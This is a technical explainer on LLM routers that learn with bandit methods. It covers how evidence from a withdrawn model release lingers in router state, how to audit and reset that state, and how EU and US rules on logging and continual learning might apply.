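A difference between the two states isn't always harmful. On MSN, a policy trained on one day's data and then frozen earned 73% as many clicks the next day as a policy trained on that next day's data, and 46% as many the day after that. News goes out of date faster than most facts about a model, but a snapshot can still lack useful evidence about other models or new kinds of request.

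To separate the bad release's influence from everything else the router has learned, the auditor can build a third state by replaying the log from the snapshot without the bad release's rows. This requires a log that records versions and the order of updates. The result only approximates what the router would have learned without the release, because the remaining rows still depend on choices the router made while A looked bad.

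### Separating carry-over from chance

A model can answer the same prompt safely once and unsafely the next time, so a single comparison may mislead. Suppose the auditor repeats the test 20 times and the current state gives, on average, 12 more unsafe answers per 1,000 prompts. If this difference has a standard deviation of 4 across repetitions, the standard error is 4 / √20, or about 0.9, so random variation is very unlikely to explain the difference.

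However, repeating the test can't show whether the router reached its current state by chance. Kalvit and Zeevi's work on identical options showed that two copies of a router can drift apart even if nothing goes wrong. To estimate the size of this drift, the auditor can start 100 simulated copies from the snapshot and give each one random results at the models' normal success rates, with no bad release. If A's share of traffic ends between 45% and 70% in nearly all the copies but the real router gives A 30%, the bad release is a likely cause. If the copies range from 20% to 80%, the auditor can't tell whether the bad release or chance led to the 30% share.

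Some bandit methods limit this drift by design. *Replicable Bandits* (Esfandiari, Kalavasis and colleagues, 2022) defines a method as ρ-replicable if two runs that share the method's internal random numbers but receive independent rewards make exactly the same sequence of choices with probability at least 1 − ρ. With ρ at 0.05, at least 95% of such pairs match on every choice.

Their method tries every remaining option equally often in growing batches. It drops options only at the end of a batch, if their average falls below a cut-off picked at random from a small range. After a large batch, an option's average is nearly the same in both runs, so a random cut-off shared by both runs rarely falls between the two averages.

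This takes a lot of data. The bound on regret grows by a factor of K²/ρ², where K is the number of options. With three models and ρ at 0.05, the factor is 3,600. The published algorithm would send each model 7,200 requests before it could drop any model.

If two copies of a replicable router start from the same random seed but make different choices, an auditor can infer that the cause is probably something other than chance. But the replicability guarantee assumes that each option's rewards follow the same distribution throughout, and a bad release breaks this assumption. The guarantee therefore doesn't ensure that a router will return to its old choices after a rollback.

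UCB can't be replicable in this sense because it has no internal randomness. *Replicability is Asymptotically Free in Multi-armed Bandits* (2024) proves that no method without internal randomness can both learn to choose well and be replicable for any ρ below 1/2. The proof gradually changes two options' success rates until the worse one becomes the better one. The chance that the method mostly picks the first option moves smoothly from near 1 to near 0, so at some point it is one half. At that point, two independent runs disagree half the time.

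*Replicable Bandits for Digital Health Interventions* (2024) criticizes Esfandiari and colleagues' definition for covering only repetitions with the same random seed. Its own criterion is whether repeated studies lead to policies that are close, though not necessarily identical. This is more useful to a router's auditor, since a change from 61% to 60% in A's share of billing questions hardly matters.

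Later work studies settings closer to routing. *Replicable Constrained Bandits* (2026) applies the same-seed definition to choices that have costs as well as rewards, and *Replicable Dueling Bandits* (2026) applies it to feedback that compares two options, like the votes used to train some routers.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has rules on logging and on systems that keep learning, but they apply only to high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring, education and credit assessment. They would not normally cover a shopping assistant.

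*Article 12* of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release must also eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs affect later inputs.

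These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, partly because technical standards were late. The amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. According to the National Law Review, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems moved from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, they apply from August 2, 2028.

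None of these provisions mentions routing state, so it is only arguably covered. appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* notes that the Act doesn't specify which data to log. Suppose a hiring product routes applications between two models, and one ranks people with career breaks lower. Sending more applications to that model could create a risk that the logs are supposed to help identify. There is therefore a good case for recording the model, its version and the routing state behind each choice. A provider could reply that Article 12 requires a record of events, and that logging which model handled each application is enough.

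Whether a change in the router's estimates is a substantial modification is also debatable. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Ordinary learning within planned limits probably doesn't qualify. A provider would have a weaker argument for this if it planned for learning but never considered what a withdrawn release might leave behind.

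Providers must also monitor high-risk systems after release. An explanatory passage in the AI Act links this duty to systems that continue to learn, and says that monitoring should cover interactions with other AI systems where relevant. This description fits a router and its models fairly well. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* reports that the Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, including a template, by September 2, 2027. That guidance could clarify what providers must track in products that combine a router with models.

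In the United States, medical device makers can submit a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The plan describes future changes to the device, how the manufacturer will test them and what risks they carry. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. The agency's December 2024 guidance for AI-enabled devices covers changes that software makes automatically as well as those that engineers make. A router that moves scans from one authorized model to another can change a device's accuracy without changing either model, so a careful manufacturer would include limits on such shifts in the plan. As in Europe, though, it is debatable whether each update to the router's estimates counts as a change to the product.

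## How can the state be reset, and what does a reset cost?

An operator who rolls back a model can also reset what the router learned from the withdrawn release. Reset methods differ in how much good evidence they destroy, and the most precise ones need preparation before or during the release.

The earlier example of two models makes the reset methods easy to compare. Model A has 90 successes in 100 tries, and then a bad release under the same name adds 25 successes and 25 failures. Model B has 820 successes in 1,000 tries. The router uses Thompson sampling and starts each model with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure.

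| Remedy | A's successes and failures afterwards | A's chance of the next request | What the operator needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the state alone | 115 and 35 | 6% | Nothing |
| Clear every record | 0 and 0 | 50% | Nothing |
| Clear A's record | 0 and 0 | 18% | Nothing |
| Weaken A's record to ten results | 7.7 and 2.3 | 24% | Nothing |
| Subtract the release's results | 90 and 10 | 98% | The release's results |
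| Restore a snapshot | 90 and 10 | 98% | A copy from before the release |
| Keep a record for each version | 90 and 10 | 98% | Version names in place before the release |

The snapshot figure assumes that B's record was about the same when the operator saved the snapshot. The operator can also freeze the router and retrain it offline, which works differently and is described last.

### Clearing the record

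Clearing every record immediately gives A half the requests, but it also discards B's 1,000 results, which were accurate. If the pool had a third, much worse model, that model would get a third of the requests at first. Clearing only A's record keeps B's results. A then needs about eight tries at its usual success rate to catch up with B, compared with more than 100 if the operator does nothing.

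The command "zeph router reset" deletes Zeph's file of success and failure counts. Running copies of Zeph write their counts back when they shut down, so the operator should stop every copy first. The documentation describes the command only for this file, so the operator may have to delete the LinUCB router's file separately. To clear a single provider's counts, the operator can remove the provider from the settings and add it back once Zeph has deleted them.

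Personalizer, a Microsoft service that learned which content to show each visitor, gave customers finer control over resets. Microsoft's *How to manage model and learning settings* describes a "Clear data" page with separate boxes for the logged choices and rewards, the learned model, and the learning policy (the settings that control training). A customer could therefore clear the model and keep the logs.

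According to Microsoft's *Data and privacy for Personalizer*, clearing the logs also deleted events from a temporary store, where the service matched each choice with its reward. If a customer had cleared only the model, those events would have remained and trained the new model. Late ratings can spoil a router's reset in the same way.

After a reset, Microsoft's Personalizer gave every item the same probability until its next scheduled update. Microsoft writes that the service needed a few thousand rewards before it ranked items effectively. If a router used ratings as rewards and needed 3,000 of them, and users rated one answer in ten, relearning would take 30,000 requests.

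According to Microsoft's *Configure Personalizer learning loop*, changing the reward or exploration settings reset Personalizer's model, and the service then retrained it on up to two days of recent data. In a router, this would remove the data from a bad release that ended three days ago, along with all good evidence more than two days old. If the release ended yesterday, retraining would put its results back into the model. In *Best practice when dealing with model reset*, one customer, Perry (2022), wanted to lengthen the wait for rewards to 24 hours and asked whether the model would forget months of learning.

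### Restoring a snapshot

Restoring a snapshot brings back the router's earlier estimates, so nobody has to work out which results were bad. It also discards everything the router has learned since the snapshot was taken, including accurate evidence about other models.

Restoring an earlier state requires a copy saved beforehand. Personalizer repeatedly overwrote its model without automatically saving older versions. Customers could export the model for backup, and Microsoft's *@azure-rest/ai-personalizer package* lists separate calls to download, replace and reset the model file. In Microsoft's *Personalizer Client v1.1-preview.3*, the replacement had to be a digitally signed file. Zeph's settings allow a different path for the state file, so an operator can copy the file before a release and later point the program at the copy.

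If the router uses forgetting, the operator has to set its clock back as well as restore its records. Suppose the operator restores records from 1,000 requests ago but leaves the clock at the current time. With a forgetting factor of 0.997 per request, each record loses 95% of its weight at its first update, so the router soon has little more evidence than if the operator had cleared the records.

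The operator can also restore only A's record, which keeps what the router learned about B during the bad release. If the records are simple counts and no feedback arrives late, this has the same effect as subtracting the bad release's results from A's record.

### Subtracting the bad release's results

Success and failure counts are sums, so an operator who knows that the bad release had 25 successes and 25 failures can subtract them. LinUCB's matrix A and vector b are sums too. To remove a release, the operator computes

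A ← A − Σ x xᵀ

b ← b − Σ r x

where the sums run over the release's results, x describes each request and r is the reward.

In the earlier LinUCB example, a model's matrix had the rows (21, 10) and (10, 11), its vector was (14, 9), and the router predicted a reward of 0.86 for a coding question. Suppose a bad release then answers ten coding questions with a total reward of 2. Each question has the description (1, 1), so every entry of the matrix rises by 10, every entry of the vector rises by 2, and the prediction falls to 0.55. Subtracting the same amounts restores the original matrix, vector and prediction.

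With forgetting, the operator must subtract only what remains of each result:

A ← A − Σ γ^(L − t) x xᵀ

b ← b − Σ γ^(L − t) r x

Here γ is the forgetting factor, t is the request number at which the router added the result, and L is the request number at which it last updated this model's record. L is not the current request number, because Taberner-Miller's router shrinks a record only when it adds something to it. If the router added a bad result 200 requests before the last update, 0.997²⁰⁰, or 55%, of that result remains in the record. If another 300 requests have passed since that update and the operator uses the current request number as L, the formula removes only 22% of the original result and leaves 33% in the record.

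Subtracting too much can be worse. If the operator subtracts whole results from a record that contains only 55% of each, the matrix may no longer be valid, and the formula for the uncertainty bonus can require the square root of a negative number. The operator can make the same mistake with a capped record, such as the one in LiteLLM's April draft, by subtracting results that the router had dropped.

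Taberner-Miller's router also keeps the inverse of each matrix and the resulting weights in memory to save time. Changing A and b doesn't affect the next choice until the operator recalculates the inverses and weights.

The router can store its request descriptions in a database. Each description is 26 numbers, or 208 bytes, so a million take up about 208 megabytes. The operator would also need to keep the reward, the model's version and the request number of the update.

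A method that uses less storage is to keep a second matrix and vector for each new release and add every result to both pairs. To roll back, the operator subtracts the second pair from the first. This takes only 702 extra numbers per release and needs no log. If the router uses forgetting, the method still works as long as the router shrinks both pairs at the same time.

To remove a withdrawn judge's grades, the operator has to subtract them from the record of every model it graded.

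### What subtraction leaves behind

Removing the release's results does not remove its effect on where the router sent requests. While A looked bad, B answered questions that would normally have gone to A. Those results are accurate for B, but they may come from a different mix of questions than it usually gets. If B answers 200 of A's usual questions and succeeds on 140, its record goes from 820 in 1,000 to 960 in 1,200, and its estimate falls from 0.82 to 0.80 even though B hasn't changed. LinUCB is less prone to this because it uses the description of each request.

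A's record also lacks the good results it would have collected without the release. Subtraction doesn't change the budget multiplier or the session assignments either, because they are separate from the matrix and vector.

Evidence left over after a reset could change a router's choice of model even if it moves a score only slightly. Bao and colleagues found that rewording a request changed their router's choice 16.7% of the time, mainly because the top two models often had nearly equal scores. When they added a rule that settles near-ties in favour of the model with the better average, the figure fell to 2.4%, but the benchmark score also fell by about 0.86 points on a 100-point scale.

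Research on machine unlearning, which tries to remove particular data from a trained system, precisely distinguishes deleting data from undoing its effects, though most of this research is about privacy. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Offline Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits*, study a learner that uses a fixed dataset to pick the best option. One of their methods, called rollback, subtracts the deleted results from the stored statistics and recalculates the choice, which for this learner is equivalent to retraining on the remaining data.

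Their other method adds random noise to the scores, which makes it hard to tell from the final choice whether the deleted data was included. They find that noise often works better than deletion when the data comes from the best option and the privacy requirement is loose, because the learner still benefits from the data. This advantage disappears after a model rollback, because the data describes a version that no longer runs.

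Ye and colleagues assume that the choice of what to delete doesn't depend on the rewards. Removing every result from a withdrawn version meets this condition, but removing only the failures doesn't. In the two-model example, removing only the failures would leave A with 115 successes and 10 failures, an estimate of 92% for a model that succeeds 90% of the time. Using a drop in scores to guess when the release began can cause a similar bias, because the deleted period may include a run of bad luck by the good version.

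*Exact Unlearning in Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2026) sets a stricter standard for systems that choose while they learn. After a user's data is deleted, the system's whole sequence of policies must have the same probability distribution as if a neutral dummy user had taken that user's place from the start. Subtracting the deleted data's contribution isn't enough to meet this standard, because that data influenced the system's later choices and therefore which data it collected afterward.

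Their method adds random noise to the running totals during learning. When a user asks for deletion, it checks whether each noisy total containing that user's data could plausibly have come from the data without it. If so, the total and everything learned from it can stay. Otherwise the system retrains from that point. The chance of retraining is

ρ √(2 log₂ T)

where T is the number of users so far and ρ limits how much one user can change the system's behaviour, measured by total variation distance. With a million users and ρ at 0.01, the chance is about 6%. A smaller ρ makes retraining rarer but requires more noise, and part of the regret grows in proportion to 1/ρ.

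This is a poor fit for model rollback. A release that answered 50 requests would need 50 deletions, and 50 times 6% is more than 100%, so the result no longer guarantees that retraining is unlikely. Retraining also requires data that a router doesn't have. Nguyen-Tang and Arora treat each user as a full set of responses to every series of actions the system might take, but a router's log contains only the chosen model's answer. To reconstruct what would have happened, the operator would have to send many of the diverted requests to other models and get feedback on the new answers.

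### Separate records and newly added models

If each version has its own records, the operator has nothing to subtract during a reset, but every new release starts without evidence. Taberner-Miller's test of adding a model gives some idea of how large this disadvantage is.

The router first learned to use the usual three models, then gained a fourth, Gemini-2.5-Flash, with no data on it. The router's exploration setting was so low that the uncertainty bonus might not have brought the new model any requests. Taberner-Miller therefore sent it 20 trial requests regardless of its score before normal routing resumed. When the new model was good and cheap, the router adopted it in all 80 runs, within about 142 requests. Its share settled at about 4% on a tight budget and 10% on a loose one. When the model was cheap but bad, the router rejected it in every run. The trial requests made up about 1%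 of requests in that phase.

An operator could treat a restored model as a newcomer in the same way, but forced trials work best if the operator clears the model's record first. If A succeeds on 18 of 20 trials and keeps its old record, it has 133 successes in 170 tries, or 78%, still below B's 82%. With a cleared record, the same trials put A at 90%.

Twenty trials are not many, though. If the router receives only success or failure, a model that succeeds 90% of the time has about a 13% chance of 16 successes or fewer, which would put it below B. The simulation used scores between 0 and 1, which usually carry more information. Twenty results also can't determine 26 weights, so the router would still have little information about unusual requests. A share of 4 to 10% is also much smaller than the 71% that Mistral had before its simulated fault, so 142 requests may not be enough for a major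 model to regain its earlier share.

A new version can instead begin with a weakened copy of its predecessor's record. Taberner-Miller gives a way to do this without changing the estimates. If A₀ and b₀ are the old record, with weights θ₀ = A₀⁻¹ b₀, the new record is

A = s A₀ + λ₀ I

b = s b₀ + λ₀ θ₀

where I is the matrix with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and λ₀ is the usual starting value on the diagonal. The scale s is the desired prior strength (the number of results the starting belief should count for) divided by the entry of A₀ that counts past results. Since b₀ equals A₀ θ₀, the new b equals A θ₀, and the weights stay the same.

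In the small LinUCB example, applying this with a strength of ten keeps the predicted reward for coding questions at 0.86 but raises the uncertainty bonus from 0.30c to 0.41c. If the new version performs differently, its results change the estimate sooner.

### The price of starting again

Taberner-Miller also measured how much a router loses by starting with no record. The test used 1,824 requests, the usual three models and no spending limit, with 20 runs for each setting. Routers that started without a record had a median regret (total score lost) of 78.2, and the table gives the medians for routers that started with one.

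| Starting record | Strength 10 | Strength 100 | Strength 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Based on representative data | 65.2 | 61.9 | 55.5 |
| Same data, but with Llama's and Gemini's scores swapped | 78.2 | 89.9 | 106.9 |

A good record at strength 1,000 saved 22.7 points, or about 0.012 per request, compared with starting without a record. The swapped record, in which the worst model appeared to be the best, lost 28.7 points at the same strength but did not worsen the median at strength 10.

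The strength matters because it determines how long the old record outweighs new results. With a forgetting factor γ and a starting strength n, the two have equal weight after

−log(n(1 − γ) + 1) / log γ

requests, if the model gets a new result each time. With γ at 0.997, this is about 10 requests for a strength of 10, 87 for 100 and 461 for 1,000.

These results favour weakening a doubtful record over trusting or deleting it. At strength 10, a good record still provided more than half the benefit it had at strength 1,000, and a thoroughly wrong one was no worse than having no record. If we treat the medians as averages, weakening to 10 beats keeping the full strength when the chance that the record is wrong exceeds about 25%.

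Partly relevant records also helped. One drawn only from mathematics problems, on which the three models score about the same, gave a median regret between 60.9 and 66.7, depending on strength. Starting from nothing also made regret vary more between runs, with a standard deviation of 24.8, compared with at most 4.9 for any starting record, including the swapped one.

But a swapped starting record differs from the record a bad release leaves. The swap made the router overrate Llama and underrate Gemini. The router could correct its estimate of Llama quickly because Llama got the requests. It could then use Mistral, which scores almost as well as Gemini, so continuing to underrate Gemini would have lowered scores only slightly on most requests. After a rollback, the main problem is often an underrated model that gets no requests, and this experiment hardly tests how well weakening solves that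 problem.

This method of weakening keeps the low estimate and relies on exploration to correct it. In the two-model example, Thompson sampling initially sends 24% of requests to A after the weakening, and A needs about 15 tries to catch up with the other model. A router with a very small uncertainty bonus might still not try A.

The comparison with an empty record is also imperfect, because Taberner-Miller tuned that router separately and it explored five times as strongly as the others. In a related test without a spending limit, starting from nothing added 32 points of regret on average, but only 10 came in the first 200 requests. Some of the later regret may have come from the extra exploration. An operator who cleared a working router's record without changing its exploration setting could get a better or worse result than 78.2.

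Larger routers probably lose more in a full reset. Bao and colleagues trained several versions of their router from scratch, showing each version only the result from the model it chose. With 5,000 prompts and ten models, the router would get about 500 results per model on average and have to estimate 424 weights from them. Standard LinUCB scored 69.8 on a benchmark that combines accuracy and cost, and the best of the other exploration methods scored 70.7. Routers trained from scratch therefore did about as well as sending every request to DeepSeek-chat, which scored 70.3. The version submitted to the leaderboard, which had first learned from complete results on another set of prompts, scored 72.1.

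### Freezing the router and retraining it

If a router has a frozen mode, as Bao and colleagues' does, an operator could freeze it before a new model version goes live, log the version's results, and add them to the router's record only after deciding to keep the version. Until then, though, the router can't move requests away from a bad release, so someone has to watch for faults and demote the model by hand.

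If the router has already learned from the release, the operator can retrain it on complete results. Bao and colleagues calculate each model's weights as

(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀ r

where each row of X describes one training prompt and r lists the model's rewards on those prompts. X is the same for every model, so changing one model affects only its own r. With 5,000 prompts and ten models, the operator can update the router by running the restored model 5,000 times instead of repeating all 50,000 calls. At the average prices in Taberner-Miller's pool, that would cost about $2.65 for Mistral or $75 for Gemini, plus the cost of grading. If the operator kept the restored version's old rewards, no new calls are needed.

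A smaller set of prompts may be enough. In Taberner-Miller's tests, a starting record based on 1,680 representative prompts worked as well as one based on 8,373. Bao and colleagues' longer request descriptions would probably need more prompts. Retraining from a fixed set also discards anything the router learned from real users that the set doesn't cover.

In *Multi-LLM Orchestration for High-Quality Code Generation*, Chen, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested a way to update a model's measured results with less computation. Their system, PerfOrch, ranks models by how well they write, repair and speed up code. When a new version of a model arrives, they run it only on the problems its predecessor failed and assume that it still solves the rest. On 820 programming problems, this reduced the number of tokens the models wrote by 77 to 89%.

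The shortcut also overstated the new versions' success rates by 1.7 to 4.5 percentage points, because some of them failed problems that their predecessors had solved. For example, GPT-5.6-Luna, which replaced GPT-4o, solved 93.8% of the problems in a full test, but the shortcut gave 96.5%. Chen and colleagues recommend a full test every year to find such regressions.

With this shortcut, a new version's estimated success rate can never be lower than its predecessor's, even if the new version breaks half of what used to work. An operator who uses the shortcut should therefore also test each new version on a sample of the problems its predecessor solved, and keep the predecessor's full results in case of a rollback.
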